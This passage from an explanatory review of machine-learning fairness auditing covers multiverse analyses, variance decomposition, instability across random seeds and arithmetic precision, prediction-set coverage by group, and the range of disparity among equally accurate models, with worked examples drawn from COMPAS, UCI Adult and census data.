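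The same method's fairness scores varied widely from split to split. One dataset contained only 118 firefighters, so each test used about 39 people and some instability was inevitable. But the scores also varied on UCI Adult, where each test set had about 10,000 people. One method seemed to offer the best balance between accuracy and fairness for men and women, but its impact ratio varied so much that the researchers doubted whether it was the best choice. In Tomar's 2025 audit, new samples and seeds also often changed the recommended method.

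Friedler and colleagues also compared models that used every racial category with models that used only "white" and "not white". Under one bias-reduction method, support vector machines were consistently more accurate with two categories. The choice of categories affected the impact ratio less.

They found that most fairness metrics fell into two families, one based on selection rates and the other on error rates, and that metrics within each family tended to rise and fall together. They recommended reporting class-specific error rates along with one comparison of selection rates. In a multiverse analysis, five metrics from the same family would therefore add many results but little information.

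Their German credit data divide people at age 25, a cutoff that earlier researchers chose because it produced the most discrimination. Guha and her co-authors used the same cutoff for that dataset. Results from this benchmark therefore partly reflect that choice of cutoff.

### A multiverse of health-coverage models

Experiments that vary one step at a time can miss choices that matter only in combination. Simson and colleagues therefore varied nine design decisions together in their models of public health insurance. The data cover people under 65 with incomes below $30,000.

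| Design decision | Options |
|---|---|
| Variables left out | none; race; sex; both |
| Racial groups left out of training | none; the smallest; the two smallest; all but the two largest; "some other race" |
| Putting numbers on a common scale | no; yes |
| Age | exact; bins of ten years; three equal groups; four equal groups |
| Income | exact; bins of $10,000; three equal groups; four equal groups |
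| Coding of ordered categories | separate yes-or-no columns; one number |
| Type of model | logistic regression; elastic net; random forest; gradient boosting |
| Balancing the training and test sets | not at all; by outcome; by race; by both |
| Cutoff | a score of 0.5; the lowest-scoring 10% count as not covered; the lowest-scoring 25% do |

Multiplying the numbers of options gives 4 × 5 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 = 61,440 specifications. The researchers trained a model for each specification and scored all the models the same way, using the full test data and comparing every racial category.

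The equalized odds differences covered the metric's whole range, from 0 to 1, and were only weakly related to how well the models predicted. Their correlation was 0.192 with accuracy and 0.149 with the F1 score, which combines the share of positive predictions that are correct with the share of actual positives found. These correlations account for only 2% to 4% of the variation. Both were positive, so models that predicted better had slightly larger differences on average.

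The range from 0 to 1 is less dramatic than it seems because it includes models that nobody should use. The lowest F1 score was 0, so at least one model did not correctly identify anyone with coverage. A model that predicts "not covered" for everybody is useless, but its equalized odds difference is 0, a perfect fairness score, because its true and false positive rates are 0 in every group.

### How the variance decomposition works

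To find out which decisions mattered, Simson and his co-authors used functional analysis of variance. This method divides the variation in the results among the individual decisions and their combinations. Write *m* for the average result over all specifications. Then

effect of option *a* = average result with *a* − *m*

interaction of *a* and *b* = average result with both − *m* − effect of *a* − effect of *b*

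The interaction between two decisions is what remains of their joint effect after subtracting their separate effects. Interactions among three or more decisions are calculated the same way. In a complete grid, where every combination appears equally often, the variances of all these effects add up to the total variance, so each effect accounts for a definite share of it.

Suppose there were only two decisions, with these invented equalized odds differences:

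| | Cutoff of 0.5 | Cutoff at the lowest 10% | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Split not balanced | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Split balanced by outcome | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.50 |

The overall average is 0.50. The type of split moves the average by 0.20 in either direction, which gives a variance of 0.20² = 0.04. The cutoff moves it by 0.05, which gives 0.0025. The result in each cell differs by 0.15 from the overall average plus these two effects, so the interaction has a variance of 0.0225. The total is 0.065. The split accounts for about 62% of it, the interaction for 35% and the cutoff for 4%. The cutoff's small share understates how much it matters, because changing the cutoff lowers the result by 0.20 with one split and raises it by 0.40 with the other.

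The real results had a similar pattern. With nine decisions there are 511 possible effects, and three of them accounted for 77% of the variance:

| Effect | Share of variance |
|---|---|
| Balancing of the split | 0.375 |
| Balancing of the split combined with the cutoff | 0.313 |
| Cutoff | 0.081 |
| Each of the other 508 effects | 0.008 or less |

The 10% cutoff produced the least fair models when the researchers balanced the split by outcome, but the fairest models on average with any other kind of split. An experiment that varied only the cutoff would have led to opposite conclusions depending on how the researchers split the data.

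These shares apply only to the grid of options tested. A decision with more extreme options will account for more of the variance, and a large share may not matter in practice if the total variance is small. Simson and his co-authors tell readers to interpret the shares alongside the overall variation, and do not claim that the same decisions would matter most elsewhere.

### Very small groups

Balancing the split matters most, which is odd because a random split of a large dataset already gives the training and test sets nearly the same mix of outcomes. Balancing them should therefore barely change the model. It does change which individuals end up in the test set, which makes little difference for large groups but can determine the result for a group with a handful of members.

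Some groups in these data were extremely small, with the smallest racial category making up 0.01% of the training data. Ding et al. counted about 1.14 million records in the national version of the dataset for 2018, and 0.01% of that would be about 114 people. Splitting so small a group into training and test sets, and again into people with and without coverage, would leave even fewer people in each part.

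The equalized odds difference is very sensitive to such groups because it uses only the highest and lowest group rates. Suppose a model has a true positive rate of 60% and a false positive rate of 30% for every group, and its errors are independent. Two of the groups each have two people in the test data, one with coverage and one without, so their measured true positive and false positive rates can only be 0 or 1. The chance that one group has a true positive rate of 0 and the other has 1 is 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48%. For the false positive rates, the chance is 2 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 42%. The chance that at least one of these happens is 70%, and the equalized odds difference is then 1, the worst possible score, even though the model has no underlying disparity.

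With 100 covered people in a group, the measured true positive rate would usually be within about 5 points of 60%, and this problem would largely disappear.

Chance in who reached the test set may therefore explain much of the influence of the split. Simson and his co-authors did not test this directly, but they repeated the whole analysis five times with different seeds and found similar overall variation and similar shares for each decision. The shares are stable, but chance could still be the cause. If a few people in tiny groups determine the score, the type of split would matter in every repeat, even if a different type came out worst each time. Comparing how the types of split rank in each repeat would help to settle this.

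Noise from tiny groups would also weaken the correlation between accuracy and fairness, because a few chance errors barely change overall accuracy. The low correlation is therefore not strong evidence that a builder could remove a real disparity without losing accuracy.

### The 28 evaluations

Simson and his co-authors also scored every model under the 28 combinations of evaluation decisions, which gave 1,720,320 results. The highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart for 94.5% of the models and a full 1 apart for 5.8%.

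A gap of 0.9 between two large groups would mean that the model identified nearly everyone who had coverage in one group and almost nobody who had it in the other. Most of these extreme scores more likely result from small groups. Half of the 28 evaluations compare every racial category separately, and the other half compare white people with everyone else, which combines the tiny groups into a large one.

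Pooling groups can also hide a real disparity, as in the hiring example. Simson and his co-authors warn that it can consistently mask unequal treatment of minority groups. A low score from pooled groups is therefore not necessarily more accurate than a high score from separate groups.

Some of the spread could also come from the discouraged option of leaving racial groups out of the test data, but it cannot explain most of the spread. The option removes only groups that the builder had already dropped from training, so it doesn't affect the fifth of models that were trained on every group. Only 5.5% of all models had a spread below 0.9. Even if all of these were trained on every group, at least 72% of the models trained on every group would still have a spread of 0.9 or more.

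Testing on only part of the population probably matters more, since it makes tiny groups even smaller. Six of the seven test populations are subsets, a practice the researchers call undesirable but sometimes necessary.

The model they picked as typical shows that subsets can matter a great deal. It scored 0.638 on the full test data with all groups compared. Pooling groups or leaving some out can only lower that score, because neither step can widen the gap between the highest and lowest rates. On the full population, the choice of evaluation could therefore move this model's score by at most 0.638, and any larger spread would have to come from testing on a subset.

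Without the evaluations that exclude groups or use subsets of the data, only two of the 28 remain: one compares all groups on the full data, and the other compares white people with everyone else. Simson and his co-authors did not report how far apart these two scores were across the models. That difference would be a better measure of how much reasonable auditors might disagree than the 94.5% figure, which shows how much freedom a dishonest auditor would have.

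Some of the subsets are legitimate when the claim is only about the people in them. If a programme serves only citizens, its auditor should leave non-citizens out. Generalising from one place to another is riskier, because Ding and colleagues found that fairness measures differed greatly between American states. When they trained a model in one state and tested it in another, both accuracy and fairness could improve or worsen. Fairness measures were more stable from year to year than accuracy.

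The choice of model-design decisions raises fewer concerns of this kind. The researchers also discouraged leaving racial groups out of training, and the most extreme version of this option discarded 27% of the training data. But neither this decision nor any combination involving it had one of the ten largest effects, so the discouraged option does not account for most of the variation between models.

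Readers can check some of this on an interactive page by Simson and colleagues, which shows the scores of individual models and lets readers replace the equalized odds difference with the demographic parity gap. The demographic parity gap doesn't split each group by true outcome, so each group's rate is calculated from more people, although a group of two or three would still be too small for a reliable rate.

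### Running only 1% of the specifications

Training 61,440 models takes a lot of computation, so the researchers tested whether a sample would be enough. They drew 50 random samples at each of four sizes (1%, 5%, 10% and 20% of the results) and repeated the variance decomposition on every sample.

With a 1% sample, or about 614 specifications, the estimated shares had an average correlation of 0.996 with the shares from the full grid. This figure mostly reflects the few large effects. The rank correlation, which gives small effects equal weight, was 0.529, and it rose to 0.937 with a 20% sample. A small sample is therefore enough to identify the main influences but not to rank the minor ones.

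A small random sample can miss rare results. If 60 of the 61,440 specifications failed an audit, a random 1% sample would contain at least one of them only about 45% of the time, so a sample would not support a claim that no reasonable specification fails. An auditor could instead use a sample to identify the decisions that matter most, then run every combination of those. Sampling also would not correct faults in the metric. If tiny groups distort the scores, the sampled scores would be distorted too.

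Evaluation decisions are much easier to vary, because the auditor can rescore a finished model without retraining it. Simson et al. recommend this as a low-effort first step.

### Prediction sets for jobseekers

A later multiverse analysis, *Conformal Prediction and the Many-Worlds of Fairness* (2026), examines whether models' uncertainty estimates are equally reliable. Broden, Simson and Kern compared 900 ways of building models that predict long-term unemployment from German administrative records. Employment offices in several countries have experimented with such models to identify jobseekers who may need help.

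Each model gives a set of possible outcomes instead of a single prediction. For one person it might predict unemployment of less than 6 months, and for another "less than 6 months or 6 to 12 months". The method, called conformal prediction, works in three steps:

1. Train a model that gives a probability for each outcome.
2. Use separate records with known outcomes to choose a threshold, so that the sets would contain the true outcome for a chosen share of people, such as 90%.
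3. For each new person, include every outcome that meets the threshold.

Coverage is the share of sets that contain the true outcome. The method guarantees 90% coverage on average over the whole population, but not within each group. In an invented example where 90% of jobseekers are German and 10% are foreign, coverage of 92% for Germans and 72% for foreigners still averages 90%. An employment office that relied on the overall guarantee would then be using sets that miss the true outcome for 28% of its foreign jobseekers.

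Broden and colleagues measured coverage and average set size for four groups defined by gender and nationality. They found that minority groups can have systematically lower coverage, that design decisions affect how uncertain the predictions are for different groups, and that reducing uncertainty does not always go together with good coverage for every group. One reason is that larger sets are more likely to include the true outcome. If there are only two possible outcomes, a set containing both is always correct but gives the caseworker no information. Smaller sets indicate less uncertainty, but they may more often leave out the true outcome for some groups.

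If an office automates only the confident predictions and sends the rest to a caseworker, a group with larger prediction sets will face more manual reviews. That could protect its members from the model's errors or expose them to a caseworker's prejudice.

Equalising coverage can require larger sets for one group. Broden and her co-authors cite experiments by Cresswell and colleagues in which equalising coverage increased disparities in the decisions that followed. Cresswell and colleagues suggested equalising average set size instead. An auditor who wants to call such a system fair must therefore choose between equal coverage and equal set size, as with predictive value and error rates in COMPAS.

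## Repeated runs with every declared choice held fixed

A disparity can change even when nobody alters the data preparation, the model choice, or anything else an auditor could list. Training usually involves random steps, so running the same program twice on the same data can produce two different models. Even a finished model can give slightly different scores on different chips, because chips round numbers differently. Before attributing a change in disparity to missing data or a cleaning method, an analyst needs to know how much the disparity changes in ordinary repeats.

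### Retraining on the same data

A neural network starts with random weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and processes the records in random order. Fixing the random seed should make both steps repeat exactly. Qian, Pham and colleagues (2021), in *Are My Deep Learning Systems Fair?*, tested whether the fairness results then repeat too. They ran 27 published methods of training image classifiers, 22 of them meant to reduce bias, 16 times each with the same data, settings and seed. The only remaining differences came from the software, which divides calculations among many processors and may add up the pieces in a different order each time. The order slightly affects the total because computers round as they go.

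With one method, the demographic parity gap between men and women ranged from 27.3% to 39.9% across the 16 runs, the widest range that Qian and colleagues found in 189 combinations of method and metric. With another method, whose gap was an average over many image labels, it varied by less than 0.1 percentage points. Smaller differences can also matter. One run scored 17.9% on a measure of disparate impact and its repeat scored 20.4%, on either side of a 20% limit used in an American legal case.

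A single run can also make a bias-reduction method look useful when it increases bias on average. One method had a bias score of 6.1% in one run, compared with 7.8% in a run of ordinary training. Over 16 runs, it averaged 8.7%, compared with 7.4% for ordinary training. Single runs could mislead in this way in 14 of 154 comparisons. In a poster with the same title, Qian (2022) reports that fairness was more variable with the bias-reduction method than without it in about a third of the comparisons. Yet only 11 of the 32 relevant conference papers that the team surveyed used more than one run.

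### The order of the training data

In *On The Impact of Machine Learning Randomness on Group Fairness*, Ganesh, Chang and colleagues (2023) investigated which random steps affect group fairness most. They trained a small neural network 50 times in each setting to predict which Californians earned more than $50,000, using the same training and test records throughout. They then averaged the gaps between men and women in true and false positive rates.

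When the runs had different starting weights but the same data order, their gaps rose and fell almost together during training, with an average correlation of 0.94. When they had the same starting weights but different data orders, the correlation was 0.04. The same pattern appeared in two other datasets and with two other fairness metrics.

The records a model has seen most recently in training have the most influence on it. The gap often changed sharply from one pass through the data to the next and had still not settled after 3,000 passes, although accuracy levelled off within the first 100. Women earning more than $50,000 were the smallest group in the training data, and the model's predictions changed most often for them. Because the group was so small, these changes had little effect on overall performance, but they were frequent enough to shift the true positive rate for women.

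Because the gap changes from one training pass to the next, a builder can estimate its variation from a single run. Ganesh and colleagues found that the scores from 200 successive passes in one run had almost the same distribution as the scores from 200 separate runs. But the same instability makes cheating easy. One extra pass with the records in a carefully chosen order improved fairness about as much as established bias-reduction methods did, and a different order made fairness much worse while preserving overall accuracy. A company could also stop training when the gap happens to be small. An audit would then describe the chosen model correctly but give a poor idea of what the next retraining would produce.

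### What a sampling interval leaves out

Fairness studies that report uncertainty usually give a confidence interval for one trained model, which reflects only random variation in who was in the test data. Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026), in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*, compared such intervals with the variation between runs that differed only in their random seed. They adapted a speech-recognition model six times and measured the share of words it got wrong for each ethnic group. For Black speakers, the group with the highest error rate, the six results spanned 4.68 percentage points, while the 95% interval for a single run was 1.76 points wide.

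More test data does not remove the variation across seeds. In a separate test on accents, Ginjala and colleagues replaced 2,333 recordings with a better-balanced set of 8,998. The sampling interval for the ratio between the highest and lowest error rates became nine times narrower, but the standard deviation across seeds barely changed, from 1.27 to 1.22.

The usual accuracy checks would not have revealed the unstable models either. On recordings similar to the training data, the six models' error rates were within 0.04 points of one another. On a more varied collection, they were up to 8.57 points apart, and the model with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second.

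The researchers also varied how much the model compressed the audio. In a grid of three seeds and three compression levels, the seed accounted for 85.3% of the variation in the ethnicity gap and compression for 8.3%, but compression accounted for about 90% of the variation in the age and gender gaps. Each grid had only nine runs, so these shares are rough. A larger and more diverse training set reduced the seed's influence. Results varied more between seeds than between compression levels on 23 of 30 measures with 460 hours of training speech, but on only 6 with 960 hours.

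Some procedures hardly vary between runs. *Fairness Theatre* (2026), a study of a vendor's early-warning system, used 20 different seeds to rerun a method that adjusts the system's predictions. The results by gender and residency were the same every time. The adjustment for age changed 86 of about 42,000 predictions in 19 runs and 87 in the other. Adjusting existing predictions probably involves less randomness than training a neural network, so auditors cannot use an estimate of seed variation from a different kind of system.

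### Whether a person gets the same decision each time

Two models can have the same gap between groups and still disagree about many individuals. Cooper, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Arbitrariness and Social Prediction*, measure this with self-consistency, the probability that two models from the same training process give a person the same decision. Suppose that a builder trains *B* models, of which *B*₁ give the person a positive decision and *B*₀ a negative one. Then

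self-consistency = 1 − 2*B*₀*B*₁ / [*B*(*B* − 1)]

The fraction is the share of model pairs that disagree. For 100 models, self-consistency is 1 if they all agree, 0.82 if they split 90 to 10, and about 0.5 if they split evenly, which is the level of agreement expected from coin tosses.

Cooper and colleagues usually trained 101 models, each on a new sample drawn with replacement from the same training records, and tested them all on the same people. The models therefore differ in more than their random seed, and the results show how much a decision depends on which people happened to be in the training data.

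With random forests trained on the COMPAS records, predictions for about half the people in the test data had a self-consistency below 0.7, meaning at least 19 of the 101 models disagreed with the majority. For nearly a quarter of the people, the models were split almost evenly. Decisions were about equally arbitrary for the racial groups compared. In UCI Adult, most people's predictions were much more consistent, but men's were less consistent than women's. High self-consistency doesn't guarantee accuracy, because all 101 models could be wrong about the same person.

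### Why averaging models can shrink a gap

In a hypothetical set of five retrained models, the false positive rate is higher for group A in three models, by 6, 4 and 1 percentage points, and higher for group B in the other two, by 5 and 6 points. The average size of the gaps is 4.4 points. But if an analyst averages each group's rate over all five models before comparing the groups, the gap is zero, because the differences in opposite directions cancel out. If all five differences had been in the same direction, the gap would still be 4.4 points.

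Cooper and colleagues found small gaps when they averaged error rates in this way. They then built a system in which the models vote, and it makes no prediction for anyone whose self-consistency is below 0.75. With 101 models, at least 87 must agree for the system to make a prediction. In a second version, each voter was a combination of many models, which made the votes more consistent and left fewer people without a prediction.

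| Data and groups | Error rate compared | Gap after averaging single models | Gap with voting | Gap with combined voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCI Adult, by sex | False negative | 6.3 points | 4.1 | 5.8 |
| New York mortgages, by ethnicity | False negative | 0.7 points | 1.1 | 2.2 |
| COMPAS, by race | False positive | 2.1 points | 3.0 | 1.8 |

Cooper and colleagues conclude that most of the standard datasets are close to fair after accounting for arbitrariness, and that researchers who compared only a few individual models may have mistaken chance for bias. The small gaps in the table support this for the mortgage and COMPAS models. But voting did not reliably reduce the gap further. In the mortgage data, it lowered the error rate more for one group than for the other, so the gap grew even though both groups' error rates fell.

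Leaving out the uncertain cases also changes the estimand. In UCI Adult, the models would have been wrong about nearly 40% of the people for whom the first voting system made no prediction, compared with 17% of people overall. The 4.1-point gap therefore describes only the easier cases, and the harder ones must be decided another way. With random forests on the COMPAS data, almost half the cases would have fallen below the threshold.

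The 2-point gap for COMPAS does not refute ProPublica's finding of a 21-point gap, because ProPublica studied the scores that Northpointe's product had given to defendants, while Cooper and colleagues trained new models on the same records. The average of many models is useful for judging a training method or a dataset, but a defendant scored by one deployed model is affected by that model's errors, even if a retrained version would have erred in the other direction.

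### The rerun baseline

Variation between runs also affects audits used to recommend a way to reduce bias. Tomar audited four census prediction tasks, each with 28 ways of dividing the data by year or state and five seeds, for a total of 560 combinations. For each combination, Tomar compared ordinary training with four bias-reduction methods and recommended one under a fixed rule. Tomar then hid some or all of the race and sex labels from the methods to see whether the recommendation changed.

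The recommendation changed in 37.3% of comparisons when demographic labels were missing. It changed more often, in the 53.8% of comparisons mentioned earlier, in reruns with a new seed and all the labels present, so the 37.3% figure does not by itself show that missing demographic data makes these audits unreliable.

A raw rate of change means little without such a baseline, because it depends on how close the candidate methods were. If an audit chose among five methods at random, two runs would disagree 80% of the time whether or not anyone had hidden the labels. Many of Tomar's recommendations were decided by small margins. The 37.3% falls to 18.1% after excluding changes in which either audit preferred its chosen method by less than one percentage point. The baseline also depends on the rule for choosing a method. It was 33.6% when the audit chose the method with the smallest demographic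 parity gap, and 66.7% when it chose by equalized odds among methods about as accurate as ordinary training.

The two rates are not fully comparable, because only the reruns drew new records. With the records held fixed, the baseline would be lower and could be below 37.3%. The study therefore shows that hiding labels changed the recommendation less often than rerunning the entire audit did, but not that hiding labels matters less than the random steps in the algorithms. Tomar also kept all the labels for measuring the final disparities, so the results do not apply to an auditor who lacks them at that stage.

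When Tomar hid every label, the rate rose to 60.2%, above the baseline. But without labels, two of the bias-reduction methods produced exactly the same predictions as ordinary training. The audit broke these ties alphabetically, so much of the apparent change was only in the method's name. Treating the three methods as one reduces the rate to 43.7%.

A baseline can also show that part of an effect is real. One method sets a different cutoff for each group to make their error rates equal. In 73.4% of the cases where it lowered accuracy for the worst-served combination of race and sex, a different combination became the worst served. The baseline from ordinary reruns was 58.4%, and the confidence intervals for the two rates do not overlap. The method therefore seems to change which combination is worst served, but its rate is only 15 percentage points above the baseline.

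### Changing only the arithmetic

In *Same Model, Different People*, Zhang and Chu (2026) held the trained models, records and cutoffs fixed for four tasks (predicting income, employment, mortgage approval and hospital readmission) and changed only how computers carried out the calculations. They tested three types of conventional model and two language models. The language models, with 4 billion and 24 billion parameters, read each person's record as text and chose between two answers.

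A computer stores each number with a limited number of binary digits and rounds off the rest. Write *s* for a person's score, *t* for the cutoff and *δ* for the error that rounding adds to the score. The decision can change only if

|*s* − *t*| ≤ |*δ*|

so rounding affects only people whose scores are already close to the cutoff.

Standard 32-bit arithmetic gave the same result as more precise 64-bit arithmetic for all 204,204 of the smaller language model's decisions. TF32, a faster mode that some software turns on by default, rounds more coarsely. It changed 41 decisions on one Nvidia chip and 39 on another. Only 22 decisions changed on both chips, so whose decisions changed depended partly on the hardware.

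These ordinary changes in arithmetic changed none of the 312 verdicts under the tests Zhang and Chu specified in advance, which gave every record equal weight. One verdict changed when they weighted the census records to represent California's population. The smaller language model's demographic parity gap by sex was 0.04999, just under a limit of 0.05, and TF32 moved it to 0.0501 on one chip and 0.0503 on the other. The standard error of the gap was 0.0062, so neither change is evidence of a wider disparity.

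Very small groups can be almost as sensitive. The readmission data included only 43 Hispanic cases in which the patient returned to hospital. With TF32, the smaller model flagged 10 of these cases instead of 11. This changed the verdict under some alternative significance tests, but not under exact tests, which suit small groups better.

Companies often save money by running models with 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. These deployments can also use different software or round the model's weights, so the arithmetic may not be the only cause of their effects. The deployments changed up to 4.1% of the smaller language model's decisions on a task. No verdict changed under the four-fifths rule, but some did under a test that allowed gaps of up to 0.05. The table divides those verdicts by whether the 95% sampling interval for the original gap contained 0.05.

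| Models | Interval contained 0.05 | Interval did not contain 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Smaller language model and conventional models | 6 of 17 verdicts changed | 0 of 43 changed |
| Larger language model | 2 of 5 changed | 0 of 15 changed |

Both changes for the larger model occurred in predicting employment, where Zhang and Chu compared men and women. With 32-bit arithmetic, the model selected 45% of people and failed, with a demographic parity gap of 0.057 and an equalized odds difference of 0.052. An 8-bit deployment selected 54% and passed, as the two measures fell to 0.042 and 0.039. The 8-bit deployment raised most people's scores, which had much the same effect as lowering the cutoff, and the selection rate rose more for women than for men.

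When Zhang and Chu made both versions select the same number of people, the 8-bit version's demographic parity gap was 0.054, which again failed. Its equalized odds difference narrowly passed at 0.048, but the change from the 32-bit version was too small to distinguish from chance. The 8-bit version had passed the declared audit, but there was no clear evidence that it was fairer.

Retraining usually had a larger effect than changing the arithmetic. When Zhang and Chu retrained one of the conventional models with a single new seed, 3.4% to 8.0% of its decisions changed, depending on the task. One gap moved by 0.059. Six of the model's 60 verdicts changed, all of them about statistical significance or equivalence and none about whether a gap exceeded 0.05.

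### Distance from the criterion

Verdicts near a criterion are more likely to change when a run is repeated than verdicts far from it. In the first row of the table, the six verdicts that changed had gaps between 0.002 and 0.021 away from the 0.05 limit, and the four closest of all 60 changed. An auditor who flagged the 17 verdicts closest to the limit would have caught all six. Zhang and Chu noticed the pattern in the first row only after seeing the results, but they fixed the rule for the second row in advance.

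To judge whether a verdict will hold after retraining, an auditor should compare the result's distance from the criterion with the variation between retrained models. The gaps in the 16 models that Qian and colleagues trained ranged from 27.3% to 39.9%, but all 16 would fail a limit of 20%. The scores of 17.9% and 20.4% were much closer together, yet they fell on opposite sides of that limit. For a claim about one deployed model, the auditor needs that model's decisions, calculated with the arithmetic and software the company uses.

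A verdict can change even when the sampling interval is narrow. In the employment task, the smaller language model originally selected fewer than 0.1% of people, although about 45% had jobs. In a later exploratory test, Zhang and Chu lowered the cutoff so that the model selected about 46%. Deploying the model at 8-bit precision then changed 13% of its decisions and reduced the equalized odds difference from 0.074 to 0.046. This changed the verdict from fail to pass, although the original sampling interval, 0.065 to 0.081, was entirely above the limit.

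## How far disparity can differ among equally accurate models

Random seeds and rounding change a model's disparity by accident. A builder can also deliberately search for a model that is as accurate as the current one but has a smaller gap between groups. This search can succeed only because many models with nearly equal accuracy decide differently about individuals or groups, which is called model multiplicity.

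To study this, researchers define a set of good models. They choose a class of models, such as all logistic regressions on certain variables, and a measure of loss, such as the error rate. The set contains every model in the class whose loss is within a tolerance ε of the lowest:

loss(model) ≤ lowest loss + ε

Many papers call this the Rashomon set, after a 1950 film in which several people give credible but incompatible accounts of one crime. According to *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, 2026), researchers can compute the whole set for linear models and small decision trees. For most other model classes, they have to search or sample, and may miss the extremes.

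### A bound from error rates

When two yes/no models disagree about a person, exactly one of them is wrong. If their error rates are *e*₁ and *e*₂, they can disagree about at most *e*₁ + *e*₂ of the population. They disagree about fewer people if they are both wrong about some of the same people.

This also limits how far apart their demographic parity gaps can be. Suppose there are two groups, A and B, and B is the smaller, with a share *p* of the population. Let *d*A and *d*B be the shares of each group on which the models disagree. Then

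(1 − *p*) *d*A + *p* *d*B ≤ *e*₁ + *e*₂

A group's selection rate can differ between the models by no more than the share of the group they disagree about, so the gap can differ by at most *d*A + *d*B. Since *p* is no larger than 1 − *p*, the left-hand side is at least *p*(*d*A + *d*B). Dividing by *p* gives

change in gap ≤ (*e*₁ + *e*₂) / *p*

For two models with 2% error and a group that makes up 20% of the population, the bound is 0.04 / 0.20 = 0.20, or 20 percentage points. An invented example with 1,000 applicants reaches it:

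| | Group A (800 people) | Group B (200 people) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 400 (50%) | 80 (40%) | 10 points |
| Selected by model 1 | 400 (50%) | 60 (30%) | 20 points |
| Selected by model 2 | 400 (50%) | 100 (50%) | none |

Model 1 wrongly rejects 20 qualified people in group B, and model 2 wrongly selects 20 unqualified people in group B. Both are 98% accurate, but B's impact ratio is 0.60 under model 1 and 1.00 under model 2.

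The gap always lies between 0 and 1, so the bound gives no information once the two error rates add up to *p* or more. If B were 2% of the population, the bound would be 2, and with error rates of 30% and a group of 20%, it would be 3. Predictions of reoffending are often wrong about a third of the time, and at that rate the bound is useless even for two groups of equal size. A stricter tolerance doesn't help much, because the bound depends on how many errors the models make, and two models with identical error rates can misclassify different people. Finding the actual range requires searching the set of equally accurate models.

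### Searching for the least and most disparate models

*Characterizing Fairness Over the Set of Good Models Under Selective Labels* (Coston, Rambachan and Chouldechova, 2021) presents a method for finding both ends of the range. The method minimises or maximises disparity while limiting loss, whereas most methods for training fairer models minimise loss while limiting disparity. It trains a series of models on reweighted records, raising the penalty for inaccuracy when loss exceeds the limit and lowering it when loss is below the limit.

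They applied it to ProPublica's COMPAS data, using logistic regressions on age and number of prior offences. They allowed any model whose training loss was within 1% of COMPAS's. The table shows the average score for Black defendants minus the average for white defendants in the test data, where scores range from 0 to 1.

| Defendants compared | Least disparate good model | Most disparate good model | COMPAS |
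|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.060 | 0.120 | 0.194 |
| Those who reoffended | 0.049 | 0.125 | 0.156 |
| Those who did not | 0.044 | 0.117 | 0.174 |

The standard errors are between 0.004 and 0.016, so sampling error cannot explain the width of these ranges. Among all defendants, the disparity varied by 0.18 across the good models, and which group had the higher average score depended on the model. Among people with the same outcome, however, every good model gave Black defendants higher scores on average. Without losing accuracy, a builder limited to these two variables could have reduced those differences but not removed them.

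COMPAS had a larger disparity than any of the good models on all three measures. Coston and colleagues conclude that its disparities would be hard to justify as necessary for accurate prediction. But the comparison depends on how one converts a ten-point score to a scale from 0 to 1, because stretching the scores also stretches the differences between averages. The ranges would probably be wider with more variables or more flexible models.

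Like employers, lenders don't know the true outcomes for the people they turned down. Coston and colleagues therefore fit a model of default to the funded loans and use it to estimate the outcomes of other applications. This works only if the people who were turned down would have been as likely to default, if given a loan, as funded borrowers with the same recorded details.

They tried it on 7,414 personal loan applications to the Commonwealth Bank of Australia, 45% of which were funded, and compared applicants from disadvantaged regions with everyone else. They simulated funding decisions and defaults from models fitted to the real records so they could check the results. Their method reduced the disparity while keeping performance about the same. Testing only on funded applicants made every model's disparity look smaller than it was among all applicants.

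### Hacking intervals

The same approach works for results other than disparity. Coker, Rudin and King (2018), in *A Theory of Statistical Inference for Ensuring the Robustness of Scientific Results*, define a hacking interval as the range from the lowest to the highest value of a result that a researcher could reach within stated limits. By "hacking" they mean an honest researcher's choices among reasonable analyses.

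One version limits the researcher to an explicit set of choices, much like a multiverse analysis that reports only its two extremes. In an example with the COMPAS data, the researcher could add one new yes-or-no variable to a regression that estimated the odds ratio between sex and reoffending. If that variable multiplied the odds of reoffending by 1.5, and its frequency differed between men and women by up to 30 percentage points, the odds ratio could range from 1.03 to 1.37. If the variable multiplied the odds by 1.75, the interval included 1, so the researcher could have reported a difference in either direction.

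The other version, a tethered hacking interval, needs no list of choices. It is the range of the result over all the good models in a class, meaning those whose loss is below a limit. Coker and colleagues calculated these intervals for individual defendants, using support vector machines with a loss within 5% of the minimum. They displayed ten defendants for each COMPAS score. Of the ten with the highest possible score, nine could have received either prediction, depending on which good model was used. The same was true of two men whom ProPublica had contrasted, a white man with a score of 3 and a Black man with a score of 6. The defendants were shown as illustrations, and some were included because ProPublica had written about them.

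The range of disparities an audit finds depends on its tolerance, meaning how far a model's error may exceed the minimum. Coker and colleagues prove that a tethered interval, the range of results across all models within the tolerance, can coincide with an ordinary confidence interval. For a prediction from a linear regression on 1,000 records, their formula implies that the 95% confidence interval covers the predictions of all models whose squared error is within about 0.4% of the minimum. With a million records, the matching tolerance would be a thousand times smaller. A fixed tolerance of 1% or 5% therefore does not reflect sampling error, and the range it produces will not shrink as the data grow. The auditor has to justify it by how much accuracy the company could reasonably give up.

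### Typical models and the least disparate one

The ends of the range do not show how much disparity a builder would get by choosing a good model without regard to fairness. Dai, Ravishankar and colleagues (2025), in *Be Intentional About Fairness!*, compared the least disparate model in the set with models drawn from it at random. They counted any list of yes/no decisions about the records as a model, which gives the largest possible set.

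Suppose a person has a probability *q* of a positive outcome. The most accurate decision is yes if *q* is above 0.5 and no otherwise, and reversing it adds |2*q* − 1| expected errors. That is 0.1 errors for someone with a 55% chance of repaying a loan, and 0.8 for someone with a 90% chance. The way to shrink a gap in selection rates with the fewest added errors is therefore to reverse the decisions where *q* is closest to 0.5, from yes to no in the group selected more often and from no to yes in the other group, which in effect gives each group its own cutoff.

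Dai and colleagues tested this on three standard datasets. Removing the gap in selection rates lowered accuracy by less than half a percentage point in German Credit (1,000 records) and Heritage Health (184,308 records), and by slightly more than 2 points in UCI Adult.

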